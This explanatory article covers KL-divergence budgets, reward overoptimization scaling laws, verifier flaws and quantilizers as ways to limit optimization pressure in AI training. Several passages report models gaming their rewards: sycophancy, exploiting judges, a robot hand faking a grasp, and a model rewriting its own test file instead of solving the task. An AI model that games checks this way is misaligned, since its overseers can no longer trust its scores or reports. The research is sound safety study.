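# Optimization pressure as a capped safety budget across AI training runs

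## What optimization pressure is and what it would mean to budget it

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes an AI model towards outputs that score well on some measure. A moderate amount turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Too much can raise the score while real behaviour gets worse, because the score only approximates what people want. One response is to set a budget in advance for how far training can move a model from a trusted earlier version, with each movement away using up part of it. Such a budget would track distance rather than the computation used in training, which the European Union's AI Act already counts.

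### How a language model is made, and what the reward leaves out

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers over a very large body of text until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. They then train it to imitate example answers. In the stages that follow, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a judge scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward.

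*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes two kinds of judge. Preference tuning uses a learned judge, typically a second model trained on people's choices between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a unit test for code or a check for an exact match with a known solution. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, to reason.

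Whether the reward comes from a learned judge or a program, it is a proxy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learned judge's score is at best correlated with how useful people find the model. Models trained against such judges have learned to give long, confident, unhelpful answers and to repeat rare tokens that exploited a quirk in the judge. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Programs are harder to exploit than learned judges, but a programmed reward can still fail to measure what the developers want. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

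The stage where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls is called overoptimization. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new examples, so fresh test questions will not expose the problem if the same proxy scores the answers.

### Four ways a proxy fails

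The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. A limit on optimization pressure would help with some of them much more than with others.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get decent players, since height helps, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of this shortfall for a simple case. If the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of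 any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Because the true reward keeps rising, this kind of noise cannot by itself make a model worse, and no limit on training removes it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, so a forecaster who relies on them may underestimate damage in the worst storms. Something similar might happen with a language model if longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data. The judge may then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the decline in true reward they measured.

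Causal Goodhart is the mistake of trying to achieve a goal by increasing something that correlates with it but does not cause it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Similarly, informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write at length does not make it informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because their GPT-3-series models were too weak to adopt adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

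Demski and Garrabrant add that the four kinds of failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. This ordering is a large part of the case for a budget, because if the severe failures arrive late, stopping early avoids them. The case is strongest for extremal failures, since a judge is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, and a model that has moved little from its starting point still produces such outputs. The case is weakest for adversarial failures, where a small, well-aimed change may be enough to cause failure.

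### Measuring how far a model has moved

A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. The reference model is the trusted earlier policy from which an observer measures movement. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = the average, over outputs y drawn from the new model, of log [ new(y) / reference(y) ]

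With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a model that can only answer yes or no, and suppose the reference gives each answer a probability of one half. After training, the new model answers yes 90% of the time. Yes has become 1.8 times as likely, and log 1.8 is 0.588. No has become 0.2 times as likely, and log 0.2 is −1.609. Weighting each figure by how often the new model gives that answer:

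0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats

If the reference model splits evenly between yes and no, a model that always answers yes has a KL divergence from it of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for any policy. If the reference instead answers no only 1% of the time, a new model that splits evenly is 1.61 nats away, and one that always answers no is 4.61 nats away. KL divergence is large when a model often does what the reference almost never did, which is roughly how a safety measure should behave.

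People in the field use the term "KL distance", though Lambert points out that it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Swapping the two models in the first example changes the value from 0.368 to 0.511 nats, whereas a true distance would stay the same.

A real language model has too many possible outputs to list, so engineers estimate the divergence from samples. They draw outputs from the new model, add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the tokens in each output, subtract the reference's total from the new model's, and average the differences. The estimate depends on the prompts. A model can stay close to its reference on cooking questions and diverge widely on computer security, and an average over mostly cooking questions will be small.

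### Best-of-n, a case with a formula

Optimization pressure does not require training. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's internal numbers never change, but the outputs that reach the user follow a new policy, and its distance from the original has a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking each possible output by reward, as a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection makes such an output more likely. The log of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the average log of the factor is log n − (n − 1)/n.

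For n = 10 the result is 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds only about 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The yes-or-no model shows why. If yes earns the higher reward, the best of ten draws is yes unless all ten come up no, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The true divergence is then 0.685 nats, less than half of the 1.40 that the formula gives. As n grows, the true divergence stays below 0.693 while the formula's value grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models.

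The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest single output is far below 1. Long free-form answers often meet that condition because any particular paragraph is very improbable, but multiple-choice answers do not. The formula never understates the distance, so its errors can only make an enforced limit stricter.

### The parts of a distance budget

A working budget would need a reference, a measure of distance, a limit, a running total, an audit, and a consequence for exceeding the limit.

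The reference has to be a particular stored model that stays fixed. Developers now usually use the model from the imitation stage, but Lambert notes that the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. A developer who makes the newly trained model the next reference sets the count back to zero. A rule that freely allowed these reference resets would limit the optimization pressure between resets but not the total.

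KL divergence on an agreed set of prompts is the obvious measure. Another candidate is the maximum probability ratio, the largest factor by which the new model raises the probability of any output (1.8 in the first yes-or-no example). Gao and colleagues describe KL as a resource to be spent, and found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a comparable amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare different optimization methods. A single limit for everybody of, say, 10 nats would therefore be stricter for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

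A limit that covers several training runs also needs a running total of how much of the budget has been used. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps such a total for a single response. Its technique reduces the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text by keeping the model's output within a fixed KL divergence of a safe model, and it spreads this allowance over the tokens of the response. With a budget of 20 nats for 200 tokens, each token gets 0.1 nats. If the first 50 tokens use only 1 nat because the two models mostly agree, the other 4 nats carry over to later tokens. The paper proves that the total never exceeds the budget. However, the total resets with each response, and the cap doesn't limit what successive training runs do to a model.

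In an audit, someone other than the developer would repeat the measurement using the stored reference and the finished model. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one approach to what happens when the budget runs out. It proposes keeping a powerful AI of unknown safety within a KL budget of a weaker, trusted one, though it concedes that the resulting bounds on catastrophe are weak. Once the budget is spent, the system acts as the trusted model would. The equivalent in training would be to release the last checkpoint within the limit. A regulator might prefer to let the developer continue on condition of new safety tests.

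### A penalty makes distance costly, a cap forbids it

Most developers who train on human feedback already put a price on distance. Lambert gives the standard form, in which the algorithm maximizes

reward = judge's score − λ × KL

where λ sets the price. A penalty of this kind leaves the final distance open. Return to the even yes-or-no model, let yes score 1 and no score 0, and set λ to 0.5. The best policy under these terms answers yes 88% of the time and sits 0.33 nats from the reference. If the judge now gives yes a score of 2, the best policy answers yes 98% of the time, at 0.60 nats. The price of distance has not changed, yet the model moves nearly twice as far, because the reward for moving went up. A cap of 0.33 nats would have held it at 88% in both cases.

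Penalties and budgets are closely related mathematically. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason over images and text, uses a penalty to enforce a budget. A controller tracks a moving average of the KL divergence and adjusts the penalty's weight to keep that average within the set limit. This makes a cap fairly easy to add to existing training code, but the cap applies to an average, so individual prompts can exceed it.

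Researchers disagree about whether a penalty helps beyond limiting how far the model moves. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true reward depended only on that distance, and the penalty acted like stopping the run early, though they cautioned that the result might depend on training settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. If Gao and colleagues are right, regulating the distance matters much more than regulating the size of the penalty.

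### Whether anyone caps distance now

No laboratory has publicly committed to a cap on the total distance its models may move in training, and no known law sets one. Developers instead use this distance, measured as KL divergence, as a diagnostic. According to Lambert, researchers follow KL closely during training and compare it between runs, and a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model.

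The idea of a budget also appears in theoretical work. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support decisions in organisations, models the vendor's restrictions as a "deviation budget" measured in KL divergence. Customers can use prompts and workflow rules to shift the system's behaviour within the budget, but they cannot enlarge the budget without access to the model's weights. The model describes how vendors' choices limit their customers and places no obligation on the vendor.

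The nearest work on the official side is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It addresses when a modified model's behaviour has changed enough for it to count as a new model under the AI Act. Regulators could compare the two models' capabilities and answers directly, or they could predict the change from signs that are easier to measure, such as the amount of fine-tuning. The study leaves the threshold to policymakers and does not represent the Commission's position. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and doubted that one would arrive soon. A distance budget could work without such a forecast if someone measured the model after each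 stage of training, but it would then depend on the quality of those measurements.

The signs that are easier to measure can still miss dangerous changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reviews possible triggers for regulating companies that modify other firms' models, such as the cost of a modification and the amount of data it uses. A developer can stay just below either threshold, and a small, cheap round of fine-tuning may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

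## How true reward rises and falls as a model moves away

A distance budget is useful only if developers can tell roughly where further movement starts to do harm. To find that point, they would have to measure true reward repeatedly as a model moves, and having people judge that many outputs is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large model instead of human judges. Researchers still fit new results to the curves from that study.

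### An experiment with a stand-in for people

The stand-in was an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and measured the gold scores of its answers.

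As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. In one example, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter proxy scored its answers. Out of ten answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, and the gold model also scored it well. Out of a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model gave the tornado a negative score. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for individual questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

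### Two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

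Here a reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both come from fitting the curve to data separately for each method.

The best-of-n law has unusually strong support. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support because they chose its form with all the data in view. It also cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

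The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, equals zero. At that point, d = a/(2b), the KL divergence is a²/(4b²), and the gain is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 draws.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
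| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 |

The first nat brings three quarters of the available gain. Under this law, a limit at half the peak distance would give up only 9% of the gain, whatever the values of a and b.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so true reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where the KL divergence is e^(2(a/b − 1)). The exponential magnifies errors in b, which makes the peak hard to locate. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, but if b is really 0.4, it is at 20 nats. The same one-fifth error in b would move the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 6.25.

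The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at 7.4 nats when the peak is at 20 still yields 91% of the possible gain in true reward. Continuing to 20 nats when the peak is at 7.4 yields 82%, and by then true reward is falling. When the fit is doubtful, it makes sense to err toward stopping early.

### What moves the peak and what doesn't

With larger proxies, true reward peaked further from the starting model, because the coefficient *b* fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew, while in reinforcement learning the coefficient *a* hardly changed. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, but four times as much fresh data helped substantially.

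The size of the model under optimization mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion one and had less to gain, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes. If the pattern holds, a limit would depend mainly on the quality of the reward model, and a laboratory could qualify for a larger budget by building a better one. A regulator would also be unable to set a single legal limit, in nats, that suited every reward model.

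Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. When they varied the penalty's strength, stronger penalties made the model stop sooner on the same curve. At a given distance, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore turned the penalty off in all their other experiments.

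A more recent paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and used a separate 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Every run exploited the judge in much the same way, whether it used no penalty or one of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. This is evidence against relying on a penalty to prevent overoptimization, but it doesn't settle whether a hard cap at a well-chosen distance would work.

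*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the KL penalty slows training and that recent recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, omit it for rewards based on fixed rules. The paper proposes instead penalizing how sharply the proxy reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. In one of its runs with a language model as judge, this sensitivity spiked just as the true reward collapsed, and penalizing it prevented the collapse. A developer who drops the KL penalty may also stop computing KL, so a budget would have to require the measurement separately.

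### Why a nat buys less in reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL because each method moves a model differently. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already gives, so its distance from that model grows slowly. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model from the previous step. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately as the square of the number of steps.

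Much of that movement has nothing to do with the reward. A model might change its phrasing in ways that add to the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while using little KL, which is more worrying for a safety budget. A model that has moved 2 nats may therefore have changed in a more important way than one that has moved 50 nats, mostly in style.

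The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against distance. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but then reached a higher peak. Proxy reward would be a poor basis for a legal limit, because each developer builds its own judge and can rescale the scores. KL at least has a fixed meaning for any pair of models and any agreed set of prompts. The practical solution is to fit a separate curve and set a separate limit for each training method.

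### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to its reference model. Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

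In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and the share of comparisons a model won served as the gold reward. Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as models moved farther. Runs with looser limits often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

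Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the rise and fall in true reward.

Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This probably does not contradict the earlier result, because in direct training the model's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger model also means a larger reward model.

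Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. There are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO reaches its best possible score when it gives A and B half the probability each, but also when it gives all of it to C, which appears in no comparison. Real preference data cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so training can shift probability onto answers that no one has judged. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs tracked the quality of the summaries, so a developer looking for the peak would have to evaluate actual outputs at several distances.

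### Setting the limit from the amount of preference data

The 2022 experiment left open how a limit should depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives an answer. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons and the model may move at most K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

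They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response a candidate with probability p, so p stands for how much the data gathered on some prompts help with others. Whoever picks the pairs to compare does not know the rewards, and neither does the reference policy, whose average reward is therefore just the mean of the bell curve. Under these assumptions no policy can do better than

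gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof of this upper bound limits the gain in two ways. One uses only the distance. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of its exponential under the reference. Let the quantity be t times the reward's excess over the mean, for some positive number t. Since the reference chooses without regard to reward, the exponential averages at most e^(t²σ²/2), and so

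t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This step relies on the reward following a bell curve and can fail for rewards with heavier tails.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of those are candidates for a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy chooses the best of the compared candidates. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which yields the term with log(1 + 2pM). Both limits hold at once, so the gain in true reward can't exceed the smaller one.

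Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by log 10, which justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million would justify about 4.6 more nats. In best-of-n sampling, ten times the data supports roughly ten times as many draws.

The figure of 2.3 nats is optimistic. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling, but their construction compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses. The gain they can guarantee therefore depends on the logarithm of √M, so ten times as much data guarantees only 1.15 more nats.

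The starting level of the budget is harder to determine because it depends on p, an idealization that nobody knows how to measure for a real dataset. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does. A developer could use the rule to adjust a working budget but would need experiments to find the first one. The theorem also doesn't predict a decline in true reward. Moving beyond log(pM) nats stops helping, but true reward would stay level if the proxy used the data perfectly. True reward falls in real experiments because the proxies are confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

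### How well the data rule fits

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment at a larger scale. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user requests, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses (about 8 nats) to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

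For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained around 95% or more. Data clearly have sharply diminishing returns, but the exact shape of the curve is less clear. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M curve did just as well (99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels). The √(log M) curve was better by a statistically reliable margin only for the larger proxies.

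These fits describe the peak's height. The budget rule concerns how far away the peak is, and the support for that comes from the theorem rather than the fitted curves. Aouad and colleagues also never trained the model that produced the responses. They either picked the best of n or reweighted a fixed set of responses to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning uses many more nats for the same effect, so a laboratory could not apply a limit derived this way unchanged to a reinforcement learning run.

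### What a gold model cannot show

Every result so far uses a model in place of human judgement. This makes true reward easy to measure, but it leaves out a step where real projects go wrong. Gao and colleagues stress that people's labels can differ from what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The evaluators approved, so a gold model trained on their choices would also have scored this behaviour highly.

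Gold models and proxies may also share mistakes. Both are language models trained on similar text, and Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic setting might not transfer. For example, if both models overrate confident answers, optimizing for confidence raises both scores and looks like an improvement in the experiment. The measured peak would then come later than the real one, and a limit set at the measured peak would be too loose.

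### When a program checks the answers

Programmed rewards are useful for studying overoptimization because experimenters can train a model with a flawed checker and measure its true reward with an exact one. Several groups did this in 2026 and found no single curve like the one for learned judges.

In theory, true reward should rise and then level off, without falling. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that when a policy optimally trades a pass-or-fail reward against a KL penalty, every accepted answer becomes more likely by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a prompt 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. Wrong answers start as a quarter of the accepted ones and remain a quarter throughout. As the penalty shrinks, the model therefore approaches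 a limit of 75% right and 25% wrong, at a distance of 0.92 nats from the reference model.

Real training departs from this ideal because all prompts share the same parameters. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. They varied which wrong answers passed but kept the checker's error rate the same throughout. In the starting model, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 problems, training cut that share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 kept penalizing that answer. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With training steps about three times as large, the share in that condition rose by an average of 60 percentage points from its starting level.

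Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found an even sharper contrast in models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters doing decimal arithmetic. They made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy rose and then levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the models began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict whether accuracy would level off or collapse. Random errors only slowed learning.

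Subtler flaws produce the familiar pattern in which the proxy score rises while the true score falls. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, the model cited around eight reasons when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.87. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure by examining the checker before training and running a short pilot, but the size of the damage varied between set-ups.

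In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared two otherwise identical training runs on puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as one for which trains go east. In one run, the checker accepted a bare list of the eastbound trains. Halfway through, the model began passing the checker more often than it found real rules, and the gap kept widening. In the other run, a stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the rule, and the gap stayed near zero. The test environment *Countdown-Code* (2026) lets a model edit the file that tests its solution. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model trained only on passing those tests soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the file instead.

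The main counterexample is Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained three small coding models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on programming tasks with about three tests each, and ran comparisons with about a hundred tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But after 400 steps with no KL penalty, the first model family scored only 0.2 points worse on new tasks than its counterpart trained on the stronger tests. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The errors that the weak tests missed were ones the models already made before training. A flawed checker therefore does not always do measurable harm, though larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

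These cases differ more because of where a model moves than because of how far it moves. In the example with 30% right answers, the ideal policy moves 0.92 nats and is right 75% of the time. A cap of 0.92 nats would also permit a policy that moves just as far by favouring the wrong answer that passes the checker. That policy would satisfy the checker 77% of the time, up from 40%, but be right only 11% of the time.

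A developer also could not tell them apart from the training record. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that if a checker accepts wrong answers, the prompts, outputs, checker verdicts and model parameters look exactly as they would if all those answers were right. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. Correct answers have fallen from 45% to 42%, but the record contains only the rise in acceptance. A limit on distance uses nothing beyond that record, so it cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing some right ones. Moya and colleagues instead used outside information. They checked the true correctness of a sample of accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, which turned falling accuracy into rising accuracy in their language-model experiment.

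## Quantilizers and other designs that optimize less

A limit on how far a model moves does not stop it from moving in a harmful direction. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the quantilizer, an agent for which a limit on movement also limits harm, whatever the harm turns out to be. It is a form of mild optimization, a term for any design that makes an agent pursue its goal less than fully.

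### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action the probability that some trusted source would take it. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. The quantilizer also has a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a utility function, which scores actions and serves as the proxy reward.

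The agent ranks all actions by expected utility and collects them from the top down until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted source. As q shrinks towards 0, it behaves more and more like an agent that always takes the best action the source could take.

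If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) = base(a)/q for actions in the top fraction and 0 for those below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. In every case

Q(a) ≤ base(a)/q

The safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Then

average harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(a) × c(a)

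The sum on the right is the average harm the trusted source would do. A quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm, on average, as that source. The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative, so the bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or foresaw the harm.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee keeps a policy's average harm within 1/q times the base's for every possible kind of harm, including a harm that only one action causes. The policy therefore cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. A quantilizer gets the most utility under this limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

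The guarantee is thus the same thing as a cap of 1/q on the maximum probability ratio.

### An example with q = 1%

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut a warehouse's electricity bill. The base distribution consists of 10,000 plans that experienced managers might propose, all equally likely, and the agent ranks them by predicted savings. With q = 1%, it picks one of the top 100 at random.

Unknown to anyone, one of the 10,000 plans would switch off essential ventilation and cause $1 million of damage. The expected damage from a manager's plan chosen at random is $100. If the harmful plan is among the top 100, the quantilizer picks it with probability 1/100, so the expected damage is $10,000, or 100 times as much. An agent that always took the top-ranked plan would cause the full $1 million of damage if the harmful plan ranked first.

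Each of the top 100 plans is 100 times as likely as it was under the base. KL divergence is the average log of that factor, and the factor is the same for all 100 plans, so the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. In general it is log(1/q). Capping KL divergence at 4.6 nats would not give the same guarantee, because a rare output can become thousands of times likelier without raising the average much.

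Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore also keeps harm within 100 times the base's, at a distance of at most 3.6 nats. Its average score is slightly lower, with the winner ranking on average at the 99.0th percentile of the base's outputs, compared with the 99.5th for a 1% quantilizer. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n for today's language models as a simpler option that is almost as good.

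The same commenter explains how to build a real quantilizer from a language model. A developer estimates the reward at the chosen percentile from samples, then draws outputs until one exceeds it. This takes about 100 draws per answer at q = 1%, but about a million at q = one in a million, which is one reason to train a model to quantilize directly. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one contributor said that how to train such a model is an open problem.

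### Whether anyone has a safe base

A quantilizer's safety depends on the trusted distribution it draws actions from. If that distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a 1% quantilizer might cause one in every 100. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the harm they do. They also worry about the choice of q, which is 1% in this example, because lowering it seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the quantilizer fails, perhaps suddenly.

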